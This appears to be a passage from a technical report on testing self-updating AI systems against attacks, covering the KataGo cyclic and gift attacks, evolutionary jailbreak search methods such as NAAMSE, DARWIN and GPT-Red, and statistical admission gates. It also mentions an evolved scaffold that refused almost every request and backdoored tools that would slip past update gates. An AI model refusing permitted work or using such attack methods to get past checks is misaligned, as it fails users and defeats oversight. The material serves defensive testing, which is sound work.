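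In the top row, the version stays the same and the attackers improve from 30% to 65%. If the bottom-left figure were 5% instead of 70%, the diagonal would be the same, but the table would show both the agent and the attacker improving.

With 52 weekly versions, a full table has 2,704 cells to fill. Testing only the newest version against all 52 attackers fills just 52 of them and would reveal most forgetting.

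Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew used old opponents during evolution as well. Their "hall of fame" stores the best individual from each generation, and later candidates have to compete against a sample of these as well as against current opponents. An agent that drops a defence because the latest attacker ignores it can then still lose to an older opponent. But a hall of fame contains only opponents from one evolutionary run. In at least one experiment, individuals that had evolved with a hall of fame made steadier but narrower progress, and they lost to individuals that had evolved without one. Testers therefore also need held-out opponents from outside the run.

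### Attack, repair and re-attack in Go

The longest public record of this kind concerns KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go. It plays far better than any human. KataGo learns by playing against itself, so it is not strictly an evolutionary system, but each version its developer releases builds on earlier ones.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained attackers that make only legal moves. The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights. Each one played a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. As an attacker began to win, the researchers matched it against stronger versions of KataGo and then let KataGo search further ahead.

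The first attacker in "Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the repaired program produced a completely different attacker, which lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move (roughly, the number of positions it examines), a setting at which it already plays well beyond human strength. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move, KataGo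 still lost 72% of 50 games.

The cyclic attacker beats KataGo, which beats professionals, yet the attacker loses to human amateurs. A single rating of playing strength therefore could not have revealed KataGo's weakness.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Anyone testing with that attacker alone would have concluded that the problem was solved. But after retraining for another 1,155 GPU-days (days of work by one V100 graphics chip), the attacker won 47% of games against the same version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, using a variant of its original strategy.

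Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then examined three defences. The first was the continued training on cyclic positions by KataGo's developer. The second was nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then retrained the attacker. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, to test whether the type of network caused the vulnerability.

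| Program attacked | Attacker | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute, relative to the program's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | New "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
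| KataGo, December 2023, same defence | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same defence | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

(Wang and colleagues put the original attacker's share at 14%. Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's own training cost.)

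The "gift" attack gets KataGo to sacrifice two stones for no reason in a position where the rules forbid it to recapture. Training on cyclic positions had not prevented this. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attacker and a newer cyclic attacker to the training games, but the researchers still trained another cyclic attacker that beat the May version.

The nine-round experiment shows the difference between historical and global progress. The final KataGo beat all eight attackers from the earlier rounds. Its training data still included games from those rounds, which served as something like a hall of fame. But it lost 42% of its games against the ninth attacker, even at 65,536 visits. It also lost to an attacker that had never played any of the intermediate versions. To a human, the various rings of stones differ only slightly, and all of them are easy to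 defend against.

The same experiment shows how a weak search for attacks can make a defence look successful. The attackers from rounds five, six and eight won relatively few games against the versions they had trained to beat, so the diagonal alone suggests three successful defences. But the ninth attacker beat those versions too, and Tseng and colleagues conclude that the three earlier searches had got stuck.

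The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. The undefended 2022 version beat the final one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

The attacks' compute looks small partly because KataGo's original training used so much. During the nine rounds, however, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the defences. The high figure for the vision transformer includes the original cyclic attacker's training. Retraining that attacker took about 409 GPU-days, less than the 563 used for the transformer itself.

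These defences had some effect. The new attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, and further training did not help it. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a more efficient way to produce them. Another team, working in parallel in 2024, found that a hybrid of convolutional and transformer layers resisted cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable. There seems to be no published attack on KataGo versions released since May 2024, so nobody knows whether later training has fixed the weakness.

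### Core War and the value of old opponents

Core War, a programming game from 1984, allows a more controlled experiment because runs take little enough compute to repeat many times. Small programs called warriors share a simulated computer's memory and compete to crash one another, for example by overwriting an instruction that an opponent is about to run. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved warriors using the language model GPT-4.1 mini to generate variation.

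The first experiment evolved a separate specialist against each of 294 fixed, human-written warriors. For 96.3% of these warriors, at least one specialist won or drew, but the average specialist beat or drew with only 27.9% of all 294. Most specialists did not generalize well beyond the opponent they were evolved against.

The researchers then ran evolution in rounds. In each round, a new warrior evolved to beat frozen champions from earlier rounds. They repeated this from 96 different starting warriors and varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. To measure cycling, they counted trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Raising the number of past champions from one to ten reduced these trios by 77%. This is good evidence that training against old opponents reduces cycling, although it did not eliminate it.

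Kumar and colleagues also tested the champions against 317 human-written warriors, and the share that a champion could beat or draw with rose over the rounds. It rose even when the history held only one opponent, so changing the opponent helped even without a longer history. One evolved warrior, which the researchers chose as an example of strong performance, beat or drew with 84.5% of the human-written warriors.

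This looks like global progress, which Simione and Nolfi had not found in earlier work. But the human-written warriors are a fixed set of ordinary opponents. KataGo would have done very well on a test like that in 2022 and still lost to an attacker trained against it.

Champions from separate runs also came to behave more alike, while their code remained as varied as before. Systems with different code can therefore share weaknesses, so an owner who keeps several evolved systems as backups for one another should check whether a single attack beats them all.

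### Searching for attacks without gradients

To attack each new version afresh, testers need a method that still works after the system's structure changes. If an update replaces part of a network with ordinary code, a gradient attack may have no gradient to follow through that part. An evolutionary search only has to run the system and score its behavior, so testers can use the same attack software before and after the update. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) makes this case for MADRID, which searches for situations in which trained game-playing agents blunder. MADRID uses no gradients, needs no training, and works with any agent architecture.

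An ordinary evolutionary search may return many versions of one attack. Quality-diversity methods avoid this by keeping the best candidate of each kind. The best known, MAP-Elites, sorts candidates into the cells of a grid and lets each compete only with others in its cell. For attack prompts, the grid might have a row for each type of harm and a column for each style of persuasion. Kumar and colleagues used MAP-Elites to evolve their warriors, and replacing the grid with a single cell produced clearly weaker warriors.

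Rainbow Teaming applies quality-diversity search to language models. Dong and colleagues report that training a model on the prompts this search found made the model more resistant to attacks it had not seen. T-MAP adapts MAP-Elites to agents by scoring each prompt on the tool calls that follow, and it uses the results of earlier attempts to guide mutation. Scoring tool calls matters for the accounts agent because a prompt that produces an alarming reply but no payment has failed.

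Pai, Shah and Patel (2026), in *NAAMSE*, describe a search that starts from more than 128,000 known attack prompts and 50,000 harmless ones. It scores each response from 0 to 100, where higher means a worse failure, and chooses its next move accordingly:

- Below 50, it abandons the prompt and tries a different part of the collection.
- From 50 up to 80, it looks for similar prompts.
- From 80 up to 100, it mutates the prompt, for example by recasting it as a problem in game theory.
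- At 100, it records the failure and moves elsewhere.

The harmless prompts keep an agent from looking secure just because it refuses everything. An agent built to refuse every request scored very well on the attack prompts (4.5) but very badly on the harmless ones (79.9).

To find out which parts of the search mattered, Pai and colleagues compared the full method with one that could not mutate prompts and one that could only mutate them. The average scores were 79.8, 42.9 and 54.8. They take this as proof that the search needs both, but each figure comes from a single run of ten steps with the same random seed. The average is also an odd measure for a search whose purpose is to find severe failures. The search without mutation did find one prompt that scored 100, against three for the full method. Gemini 2.5 Flash, moreover, served as the target, the judge and the source of mutations, so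 a blind spot in that model could affect all three. (Three other models did agree that the prompts scoring 100 were successful attacks.)

Dong and colleagues note that studies often change the search algorithm, the scoring and the query budget all at once, so it is hard to tell how much evolution contributes. The reason for a tester to use evolutionary search is that it applies to almost any version of the system. Whether it finds more than another black-box method with the same query budget probably depends on the system.

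### Training attack and defence together

Several projects adapt the attackers and the defending agents in the same training loop. Dong and colleagues describe ROMANCE, which keeps a varied population of attackers and alternates between updating them and training a team of cooperating agents to withstand them. Evo-MARL evolves a population of attack prompts while using reinforcement learning to train agents to resist them.

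*DARWIN* (2026) adapts jailbreak attacks and the defence against them together. It maintains a pool of attack strategies that it can recombine, and it trains a guardrail, a separate filter for harmful requests, on the attacks as they emerge. The guardrail also trains on harmless requests in the same disguises, so it has to recognise the intention behind a request. *DARWIN* reports better detection and fewer needless refusals. The pool keeps and refines strategies that still beat the current guardrail. That makes sense for finding new attacks, but a strategy that fails in one round might work again in a later one, so testers should store retired strategies separately.

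A defence trained alongside an attacker should also be tested against attackers it did not train with. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) does this for AdvGame, its method of training an attacking and a defending language model together. The paper tests the defender against its own attacker and three outside methods, PAIR, TAP and GCG. PAIR and TAP write readable prompts without access to the model's internals, while GCG uses gradients to find strings that are often gibberish. The table shows attack success rates for one model and includes Self-RedTeam, a rival method of joint training.

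| Defender | AdvGame's own attacker | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 55.6% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 40.9% | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| AdvGame | 11.3% | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

AdvGame's protection carried over well to PAIR and TAP, which attack in much the same way as its own attacker. GCG, a different kind of attack, succeeded 25.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for AdvGame's own attacker, and the rival defence did slightly better against it. The team would have missed this weakness if they had tested only with AdvGame's own attacker.

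In *GPT-Red*, the largest published effort, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning against many defenders. They used about as much compute as the company spends on the same stage of training for its main models. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With a varied group of defenders, it had to look for each one's particular weakness. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others.

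In smaller experiments, the researchers also tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, much as Cliff and Miller had proposed. Later attackers did better against nearly all defenders, early and late, so the attackers showed little sign of forgetting. When only the attacker trained, it improved mainly against the defender it was facing and did worse against others.

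OpenAI used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. In a set of scenarios kept out of GPT-5.6's training, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on GPT-Red's methods. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a 2025 collection written by humans, but that collection is fixed and predates the model. On harder tests, which included GPT-Red's strongest attacks and a whole category of coding tasks kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Although some of the remaining failures are grading errors, this range is a better guide than the 4% to how GPT-5.6 would cope with something unfamiliar.

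### A test set with three parts

No single kind of attack can reveal all these problems. A practical test set for an evolving system combines replayed old attacks, attacks found by a fresh search against each new version, and attacks from families the developers have never used.

Replaying old attacks takes little effort and detects forgetting. It would have revealed the forgetting in the March version of the accounts agent. It is especially useful where old material can return, as in the coding frameworks that Pelleriti and colleagues recorded. The collection should include attacks that stopped working long ago. Testers also have to check that each attack still reaches its target. If an invoice names a tool that no longer exists, they should update the name and rerun the attack before counting a failure as resistance.

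A new search for attacks detects weaknesses that an update has introduced or that earlier repairs left open. Testers should give the search the same budget for every version, measured in the same unit, such as queries or GPU-days. They should run some searches from scratch and start others from the best old attackers, since both approaches beat KataGo after its nine rounds of training. They should also repeat the search in case it gets stuck. If they upgrade the attacking model between versions, they should also run the new one against the previous version, so they can tell whether a change in results comes from a weaker agent or a stronger attacker.

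Testers can use held-out attack families to detect a defence that has adapted to one way of attacking. GCG would be a suitable choice for a language model whose developers train against readable prompts. For KataGo, the gift attack served as the held-out family until positions from that attack went into the training games, and the testers then needed a new family.

Testers should report how often the fresh search succeeded and how many tries each success took. Suppose they set an attacker 25 goals, such as redirecting a payment or exposing a supplier's bank details, and allow up to 2,000 tries per goal.

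| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals reached | 20 of 25 | 20 of 25 |
| Average tries when successful | 50 | 1,000 |
| Tries spent on the 20 successes | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Tries spent on the 5 failures | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Total tries per successful attack | 550 | 1,500 |

The success rate is 80% for both versions, but a typical success against B takes 20 times as many tries. The total number of tries per success rises less than threefold, because it also includes tries spent on failed searches. Both figures are useful, since the total depends heavily on when the testers give up. Dong and colleagues distinguish between what a search achieves on a fixed budget and how much effort it takes to reach a fixed target. In the second kind of measurement, a goal that the attacker never reached should be recorded as "more than 2,000 tries", because leaving it out would make the system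 look easier to attack than it is.

Whether 1,000 tries is a serious obstacle depends on the threat model. A supplier who can send three of every 30 invoices would need years to make that many attempts on the real accounts agent, but an attacker with a copy of the agent could make them in private. GPT-Red practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the real one and got the price of an expensive item cut to 50 cents.

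Testers should also separate the effort needed to discover an attack from the effort needed to reuse it. The cyclic attack on KataGo took more than 2,000 GPU-days to discover. One of Wang's colleagues, a strong Go player, then learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

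## Deciding whether a changed version still passes

The accounts agent revises its tools after every tenth job. Running the full three-part test set after each revision could easily cost more than the agent saves. But if the company never reruns the tests, it will be relying on a result from 1 March for a version of the agent it no longer uses. The admission gate therefore needs one rule for which tests an update must go through and another for which results are good enough.

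### Which changes need a new test

The rule that takes the least effort to apply is based on which component changed. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) divides changes into four layers: the model itself, the system around it (tools, data sources and prompts), the safeguards, and human arrangements such as who reviews the output. The paper is about European law, and its series had support or input from companies including Apple and Microsoft, but the layers suit any evolving system. The table applies them to the accounts agent.

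| Change | Tests before admission | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A new language model, or a merge of several | Full | All earlier results came from the old model |
| Any change to the gate, the permissions or the payment check | Full, plus a person's approval | One bad update here weakens every later decision |
| A new tool, or new access for an old one | Partial: replay old attacks, then search for new ones against the tool and its combinations with other tools | Two harmless tools can be dangerous together |
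| A revised tool with the same access | Partial: replay old attacks, plus a short new search | A revision can undo an earlier repair |
| New memories | Partial, in batches | Memories can make an agent less willing to refuse |
| A person takes over, or stops, reviewing payments | Partial: attacks that the reviewer used to catch | The reviewer was part of the defence |
| A new colour scheme for a report that no component reads | None | It cannot affect what the agent does |

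Testers can apply this rule before running anything, and an auditor can check later that they followed it. But the size of an edit poorly predicts the size of its effect. In the NERO-Net search, small design changes affected adversarial accuracy unpredictably. Shao and colleagues' coding agent accumulated memories from ordinary work alone that nearly halved its refusals of malicious requests.

An alternative is to run the old and new versions on the same jobs and order a full re-test if their answers or tool calls differ on more than, say, 2% of them. This catches small edits with large effects, as well as changes that nobody declared, such as a supplier updating the language model. But a good backdoor doesn't change ordinary behaviour, so a poisoned tool could match the old one on every job in the comparison. A small difference therefore doesn't justify skipping the tests in the table.

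Elapsed time is a crude trigger, but the other triggers miss attackers who improve while the agent stays the same, and drift that builds up through updates too small to set them off. The company could order a full re-test every three months or every 50 admitted updates, whichever comes first, because an agent may write three tools in a quiet month and 300 in a busy one. These numbers are guesses. Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing triggers, so the company should start with frequent full tests and relax the schedule only if the full tests keep finding nothing that the partial tests missed.

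Some updates also require testing a system that hasn't changed. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's surgical risk and another uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds on the ward. An update that makes the first system more accurate could make the second worse, because the second system's makers validated it on the old estimates. The purchasing department's agent is in a similar position, since it loads tools that the accounts agent wrote.

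### Two gates in use

HarnessBank, which Dong and colleagues also discuss, has an unusually thorough gate for changes to an agent's harness, meaning everything around the language model. As Luo, Xue and colleagues explain in *HarnessBank* (2026), each candidate attempts a sample of the training tasks, three times per task, and has to pass three checks:

1. **Validity.** The results must be complete. If a sandbox crashes or a scorer times out, the software repairs the fault and runs the task again instead of counting a failure.
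2. **Activation.** The new part must send a signal when it runs, and it must run at least once.
3. **Significance.** The candidate must beat its parent by more than chance would explain.

For the last check, the software subtracts the parent's average score from the candidate's on each of n tasks. It then divides the mean difference by its standard error:

z = mean difference / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the differences, and z must be at least 1.96. With 64 tasks and a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, the standard error is 3 points, so a gain of 6 points passes and a gain of 5 does not. Candidates that pass then run on all the training tasks and are considered for the bank, which keeps the best harness for each combination of component changed and failure addressed.

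On seven benchmarks, the evolved harnesses beat the original ones by 5.1 to 15.4 percentage points on tasks not used during evolution. The difference was statistically significant on six of them, and the seventh had only 26 test tasks. Luo and colleagues also ran the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has no such gate. On one coding benchmark, it selected an agent that had solved 73.3% of 15 tasks in one run but solved only 53.3% when rerun. On a mathematics benchmark, its final agent was slightly worse than its initial one.

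The two systems differ in more than their gates, so a better test is to remove the significance check from HarnessBank itself. The researchers did this on one benchmark, and the final agent scored the same as before. But two useless changes entered the archive, one of which never ran, and the search ran to its limit of 20 rounds instead of stopping after 10. The check mainly saved effort and kept useless changes out of the archive. That has some value for security, because later versions draw on the archive.

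None of these checks tests security. A poisoned tool that processes ordinary invoices faster and more accurately would pass all three. Also rejecting updates that cause a statistically significant loss of robustness would not fix this, because losses are rarely significant in a test with few attacks. Suppose an update appears to raise the attack success rate by 1 percentage point, with a standard error of 2. The change is not significant, but the true increase could plausibly be as high as 4.3 points. The gate should accept the update only if that upper limit is below the loss the company will tolerate.

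In *AgentBreeder*, Rosser and Foerster (2025) made safety part of selection. They evolved scaffolds, which are programs that coordinate several calls to a language model, for 20 generations of ten new scaffolds each. Each scaffold received one score for capability and another for how often it responded safely to attack prompts. The software grouped scaffolds with similar code and chose parents from each group's Pareto front, the scaffolds that no other member of the group beats on one score without doing worse on the other.

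Rosser and Foerster report an average relative safety improvement of 79.4% over the safest of the seven starting scaffolds, which responded safely 40.8% of the time. The scaffolds they chose from their three runs scored 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, so two gained about 44 percentage points and the third gained 8. The 86.0% scaffold scored 62.0 on reading comprehension, compared with 78.0 for the best starting scaffold, which contradicts their claim that capability stayed the same or improved.

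One evolved scaffold scored 95.2% on safety by refusing almost anything outside its usual kind of task. It scored 49.6% on a separate helpfulness test, where the starting scaffolds all scored above 85%. The researchers excluded such scaffolds when choosing the best, but the selection rule itself would not have excluded them.

The safety scores also vary more than their margins of error suggest. One starting scaffold, Role Assignment, scored 18.0% in one experiment and the equivalent of 53.6% in another, although the stated margin was about 5 or 6 points each time. *DarwinX* (2026) points out that the same agent can get different results on the same tasks even with the model's randomness set to zero. That would hardly explain a 36-point gap, so something in the set-up probably changed. If a gate compared a new version's score with an archived score, a change like this could look like progress,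 so testers should rerun the old version alongside the new one.

A Pareto front is also a poor admission test on its own because it always keeps the most capable candidate, however unsafe. The most capable scaffold that AgentBreeder evolved for reading comprehension responded safely only 46.4% of the time. According to *Harmony Harness* (2026), adding the scores together leads to a loss of security whenever functionality is easier to gain. An owner can use either method to search for candidates, but admission needs a minimum score for robustness that capability can't offset, and another for helpfulness.

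### Weighing repairs against new faults

Most updates to an agent fix some failures and risk causing others. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, describe a simple gate in which an agent's score must rise on at least one of two sets of tasks and fall on neither. Their own rule allows some losses, as long as the repairs outweigh them:

overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z)δ

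Z is the share of jobs on which the current agent fails. L is how much the update raises the agent's overall score by improving its performance on those jobs, and δ is the largest average change the update may cause on the jobs that already go well.

Suppose the accounts agent fails on 20% of its jobs, and an update fixes a fifth of those failures. Then L is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If δ is 0.03, the update can lose at most 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.024 on the other 80% of jobs, so the overall gain is at least 0.04 − 0.024 = 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

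The gate has only estimates of these quantities. If each could be wrong by 0.01, the guaranteed gain becomes

0.04 − 0.01 − (0.8 + 0.01)(0.03 + 0.01) = −0.0024

and the gate rejects the update. Halving the errors raises the result to about 0.007, which is enough for admission, but takes roughly four times as many test jobs. As the agent improves, fewer failures remain to fix and L shrinks, so a growing share of real improvements will be too small for the gate to confirm. Cai and colleagues propose another rule that measures an update's actual losses instead of assuming the largest permitted ones, but small gains stay expensive to verify.

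Their reward is an average over the tasks that users bring, so the rule is unsuitable for security. An update that repaired 4% of jobs and created a weakness on 1% would look like an improvement, but an attacker would send more invoices of the vulnerable kind. Attack results therefore need their own limit, separate from the trade-off between repairs and faults.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the gate wrongly passes a harmful update only 1% of the time. If the agent proposes 100 harmful updates, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets in is

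1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

An attacker can exploit repeated testing by submitting 100 variants of the same poisoned tool in the hope that one passes by chance. To limit this risk, the company can divide a total error budget among the updates. If each of the 100 variants has at most a 0.05% chance of wrongly passing, the chance that any of them passes is at most 5%, even if the errors are not independent.

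Being this strict can take surprisingly few extra attacks. Suppose a version counts as harmful if a given attack works at least 5% of the time, and the gate admits a version only if a series of independent attacks all fail. With 90 attacks, each harmful version has at most a 1% chance of passing, since 0.95⁹⁰ is just under 0.01. Extending the series to 149 attacks lowers that limit to 0.05%.

Losses that the gate allows can also add up. If every update may lower robust accuracy by 0.5 percentage points compared with its parent, 40 updates can lower it by 20 points without breaking the rule. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) recount in *Statistical Gödel Machines* that Feng and colleagues studied this kind of decline in medical prediction software in 2021 and called it "bio-creep". Wei, Guan and colleagues (2026) likewise find in *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* that the performance an agent is guaranteed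 to retain depends on the losses allowed at all its earlier updates.

The remedy is to compare every candidate with a fixed baseline, such as the version that passed the full test on 1 March. If the company allows a total loss of 2 points and the current version has already lost 1.8, the next update may lose only 0.2. A later version can become the new baseline only if it does better on the full test. The company must keep a working copy of the baseline, which may be difficult if a supplier withdraws the language model.

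Two versions can also have the same robust accuracy but different weaknesses. If the baseline and a candidate each resist 450 of 500 attacks, the candidate may still fail against 30 attacks that the baseline resisted and resist 30 that the baseline did not. One of those new failures could let an attacker redirect any payment, and the equal totals would not show it. The gate should therefore list the attacks that the baseline resisted and the candidate did not.

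### What a run of failed attacks proves

If 300 independent attacks all fail, the testers can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, because a true rate of 1% would produce at least one success in about 95% of such tests. When every attack fails, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks.

The limit applies only to attacks drawn the same way as those 300. After the repair, KataGo's first attacker lost 1,000 games in a row, which puts its chance of winning a game below 0.3%, but the next attacker won 97% of its games.

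The attacks may also not be independent. If testers write 10 fraudulent invoices and make 30 slightly reworded copies of each, the agent may reject all the copies of an invoice for the same reason. The 300 copies might then provide little more evidence than 10 attacks, and 10 failed attacks only show that the success rate is below about 26%.

### Tests that can stop at any time

Testers need 59 failed attacks in a row to rule out an attack success rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, provided they decide on 59 beforehand and stop there. If one attack succeeds, they may want to continue to 93 attacks and pass the version if no more than one succeeds in total. Either test alone would wrongly pass a version with a 5% attack success rate less than 5% of the time, but using both raises the error to about 7.5%, and each further extension raises it again.

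A betting test lets testers check the result after each attack and stop whenever they like. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of £1 and bets that the true success rate is 1% instead of 5%:

- After a failed attack, multiply the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042.
- After a successful attack, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

If the true rate is exactly 5%, the bet is fair, because 0.95 × 1.042 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1. If the rate is higher, the tester loses money on average. The chance of ever turning £1 into £20 in a game like this is at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. So the gate can admit the version as soon as the stake reaches £20, and a version with a success rate of 5% or more will get through at most 5% of the time.

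| Successful attacks so far | Failed attacks needed to pass |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 73 |
| 1 | 112 |
| 2 | 151 |
| 3 | 190 |

If no attack succeeds, the stake passes £20 after 73 attacks, since 1.042⁷³ is just over 20. That is 14 more attacks than the fixed test needs, because this test lets the tester stop at any time. Each successful attack divides the stake by five, and winning that back takes about 39 more failed attacks.

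Testers have to choose the bet before they see the results. With a bet on 1%, the test takes about 120 attacks on average if the true success rate is 1%. If the true rate is 3%, the stake tends to shrink, so the version will probably never pass, even though 3% is below the limit. Betting on 3% would give that version a better chance of passing, but a version that resisted every attack would then need 144 attacks to pass instead of 73.

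The result also depends on what counts as one attack. An adaptive attacker may fail hundreds of times while learning and then succeed reliably. In the earlier example of an attacker with 25 goals, successes against version B took 1,000 tries on average. B would probably survive 73 tries and pass, even though the attacker eventually reached 20 of the goals. For an adaptive attacker, one attack should therefore be a complete search with its full budget. At 2,000 tries per search, 73 failed searches would take 146,000 tries, which is one reason to reserve such tests for full re-tests.

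### How held-out tests wear out

Whenever the gate uses a held-out test to accept or reject an update, its decision reveals something about that test. In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt showed how contestants in machine-learning competitions could exploit this without learning anything about the task.

Suppose the company has 2,000 held-out invoices, half of them fraudulent, and the gate reports each candidate's exact score. The search submits 500 candidates that guess at random. By luck, some score slightly above 50% and others slightly below. The search reverses the low scorers' answers and combines all 500 candidates by majority vote. The result gets about 65% of the held-out invoices right but still only 50% of new ones. An evolutionary search that isn't designed to exploit the gate can inflate its held-out score in much the same way, because it keeps and combines whatever scored well.

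Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reveals less information. It reports a new score only if a candidate beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 percentage point and a best score of 90%, a candidate that scores 90.4% gets the same answer as one that scores 70%. The reported best score then stays close to the true score for far more submissions.

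Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published another method in 2015, the reusable holdout. It compares a candidate's score on the data used for selection with its score on the held-out data. If the two are close, the method returns only the selection score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After a set number of these noisy answers, the testers must replace the held-out data.

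For the accounts agent, this would work well when the selection attacks and the held-out attacks are random halves of one collection. It would work badly when the held-out attacks are a different kind from those used for selection, because the two scores would often be far apart even without overfitting, which would quickly use up the permitted answers. For those attacks, the gate should report only whether the version passed, and testers should save the attacks for full re-tests. Testers also need to run them on frozen copies that can't send records back, because neither method helps if the agent remembers the attacks.

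### The Statistical Gödel Machine

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the rewrite will be useful. Such proofs are rarely available for learning systems. Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine uses statistical evidence instead and limits the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement, however many updates the system proposes.

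It first uses ordinary development data to choose a promising candidate and then freezes both the candidate and the current version. Before looking at any new evidence, it sets aside part of a total error budget. With a budget of 5%, attempt number k can receive

αₖ = 5% / (k(k + 1))

This gives 2.5% to the first attempt, 0.83% to the second and 0.045% to the tenth, and the sum never exceeds 5%. The two versions then face the same new test cases, and the candidate replaces the other only if the evidence meets the level for that attempt. Failed attempts also use up the budget, so an attacker cannot reset it by resubmitting a rejected tool. The confirmation test is a betting test that divides the stake among several bets in case one suits the candidate badly.

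The guarantee holds only if candidates cannot access the evaluator, the confirmation data or the budget record. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent with similar limits on access and recommends that people also review the evolved code before using it.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on a small numerical problem where they could calculate the true quality of every setting. They ran 2,000 searches of 40 rounds each. When eight quick comparisons were enough to accept an update, 76.5% of the searches accepted at least one that was not an improvement. None did with the Statistical Gödel Machine, but it needed 8.9 times as many comparisons.

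A simpler gate that tested each update at the 5% level, with no overall budget, also made no errors and cost slightly less. In artificial searches, though, the budget lowered the share of searches with an error from between 3% and 4% to 0.2% or less. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved updates that had no effect, and the gate with the budget ended with worse systems because it rejected more of the useful updates. A total budget is therefore easier to justify when an attacker is submitting updates, or when a single bad one could do serious damage, than when the worst outcome is some wasted effort.

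Smaller gains require many more comparisons. By Wu and colleagues' formula for their simplest fixed-size test, about 8,100 comparisons are enough to give a real gain of 5 percentage points an 80% chance of passing at the first attempt. For the same chance, a 5-point gain takes about 13,100 at the tenth attempt, and a 1-point gain takes about 203,000 at the first.

They also applied the method to an image classifier with 100 labels. The first candidate beat the current network by 11.9 points over 25,000 comparisons and replaced it. The second had looked 0.4 points better on the development data, but in the confirmation test only the candidate was correct 401 times and only the current network was correct 405 times, so the gate rejected it. Both confirmation tests drew images at random from the same pool of about 50,000, so they support claims about accuracy on that pool but don't show that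 the gains extend to other images.

Two attempts cannot show whether the error rate stays low over a long run. The paper's current version, from 2026, also treats the learning experiments from its 2025 version as exploratory, because the surviving evidence doesn't show that the accepted updates passed the test. In one case, a reported gain of 5.5 points shrank to 1.5 in a properly paired comparison.

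The gate's main limitation for security is that it tests only one score. A company could add a second test that a candidate passes only if the evidence shows its attack success rate is below a fixed limit, and split the 5% budget between the two tests.

### What the EU AI Act would require

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" uses, such as ranking job applicants, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that screens CVs would count as high-risk, but one that pays invoices probably would not.

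Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned models and adversarial examples. Providers of systems that keep learning must also deal with feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs for later learning. The Article sets no minimum for robust accuracy and doesn't prescribe which attacks to test, so providers have to choose tests and justify them.

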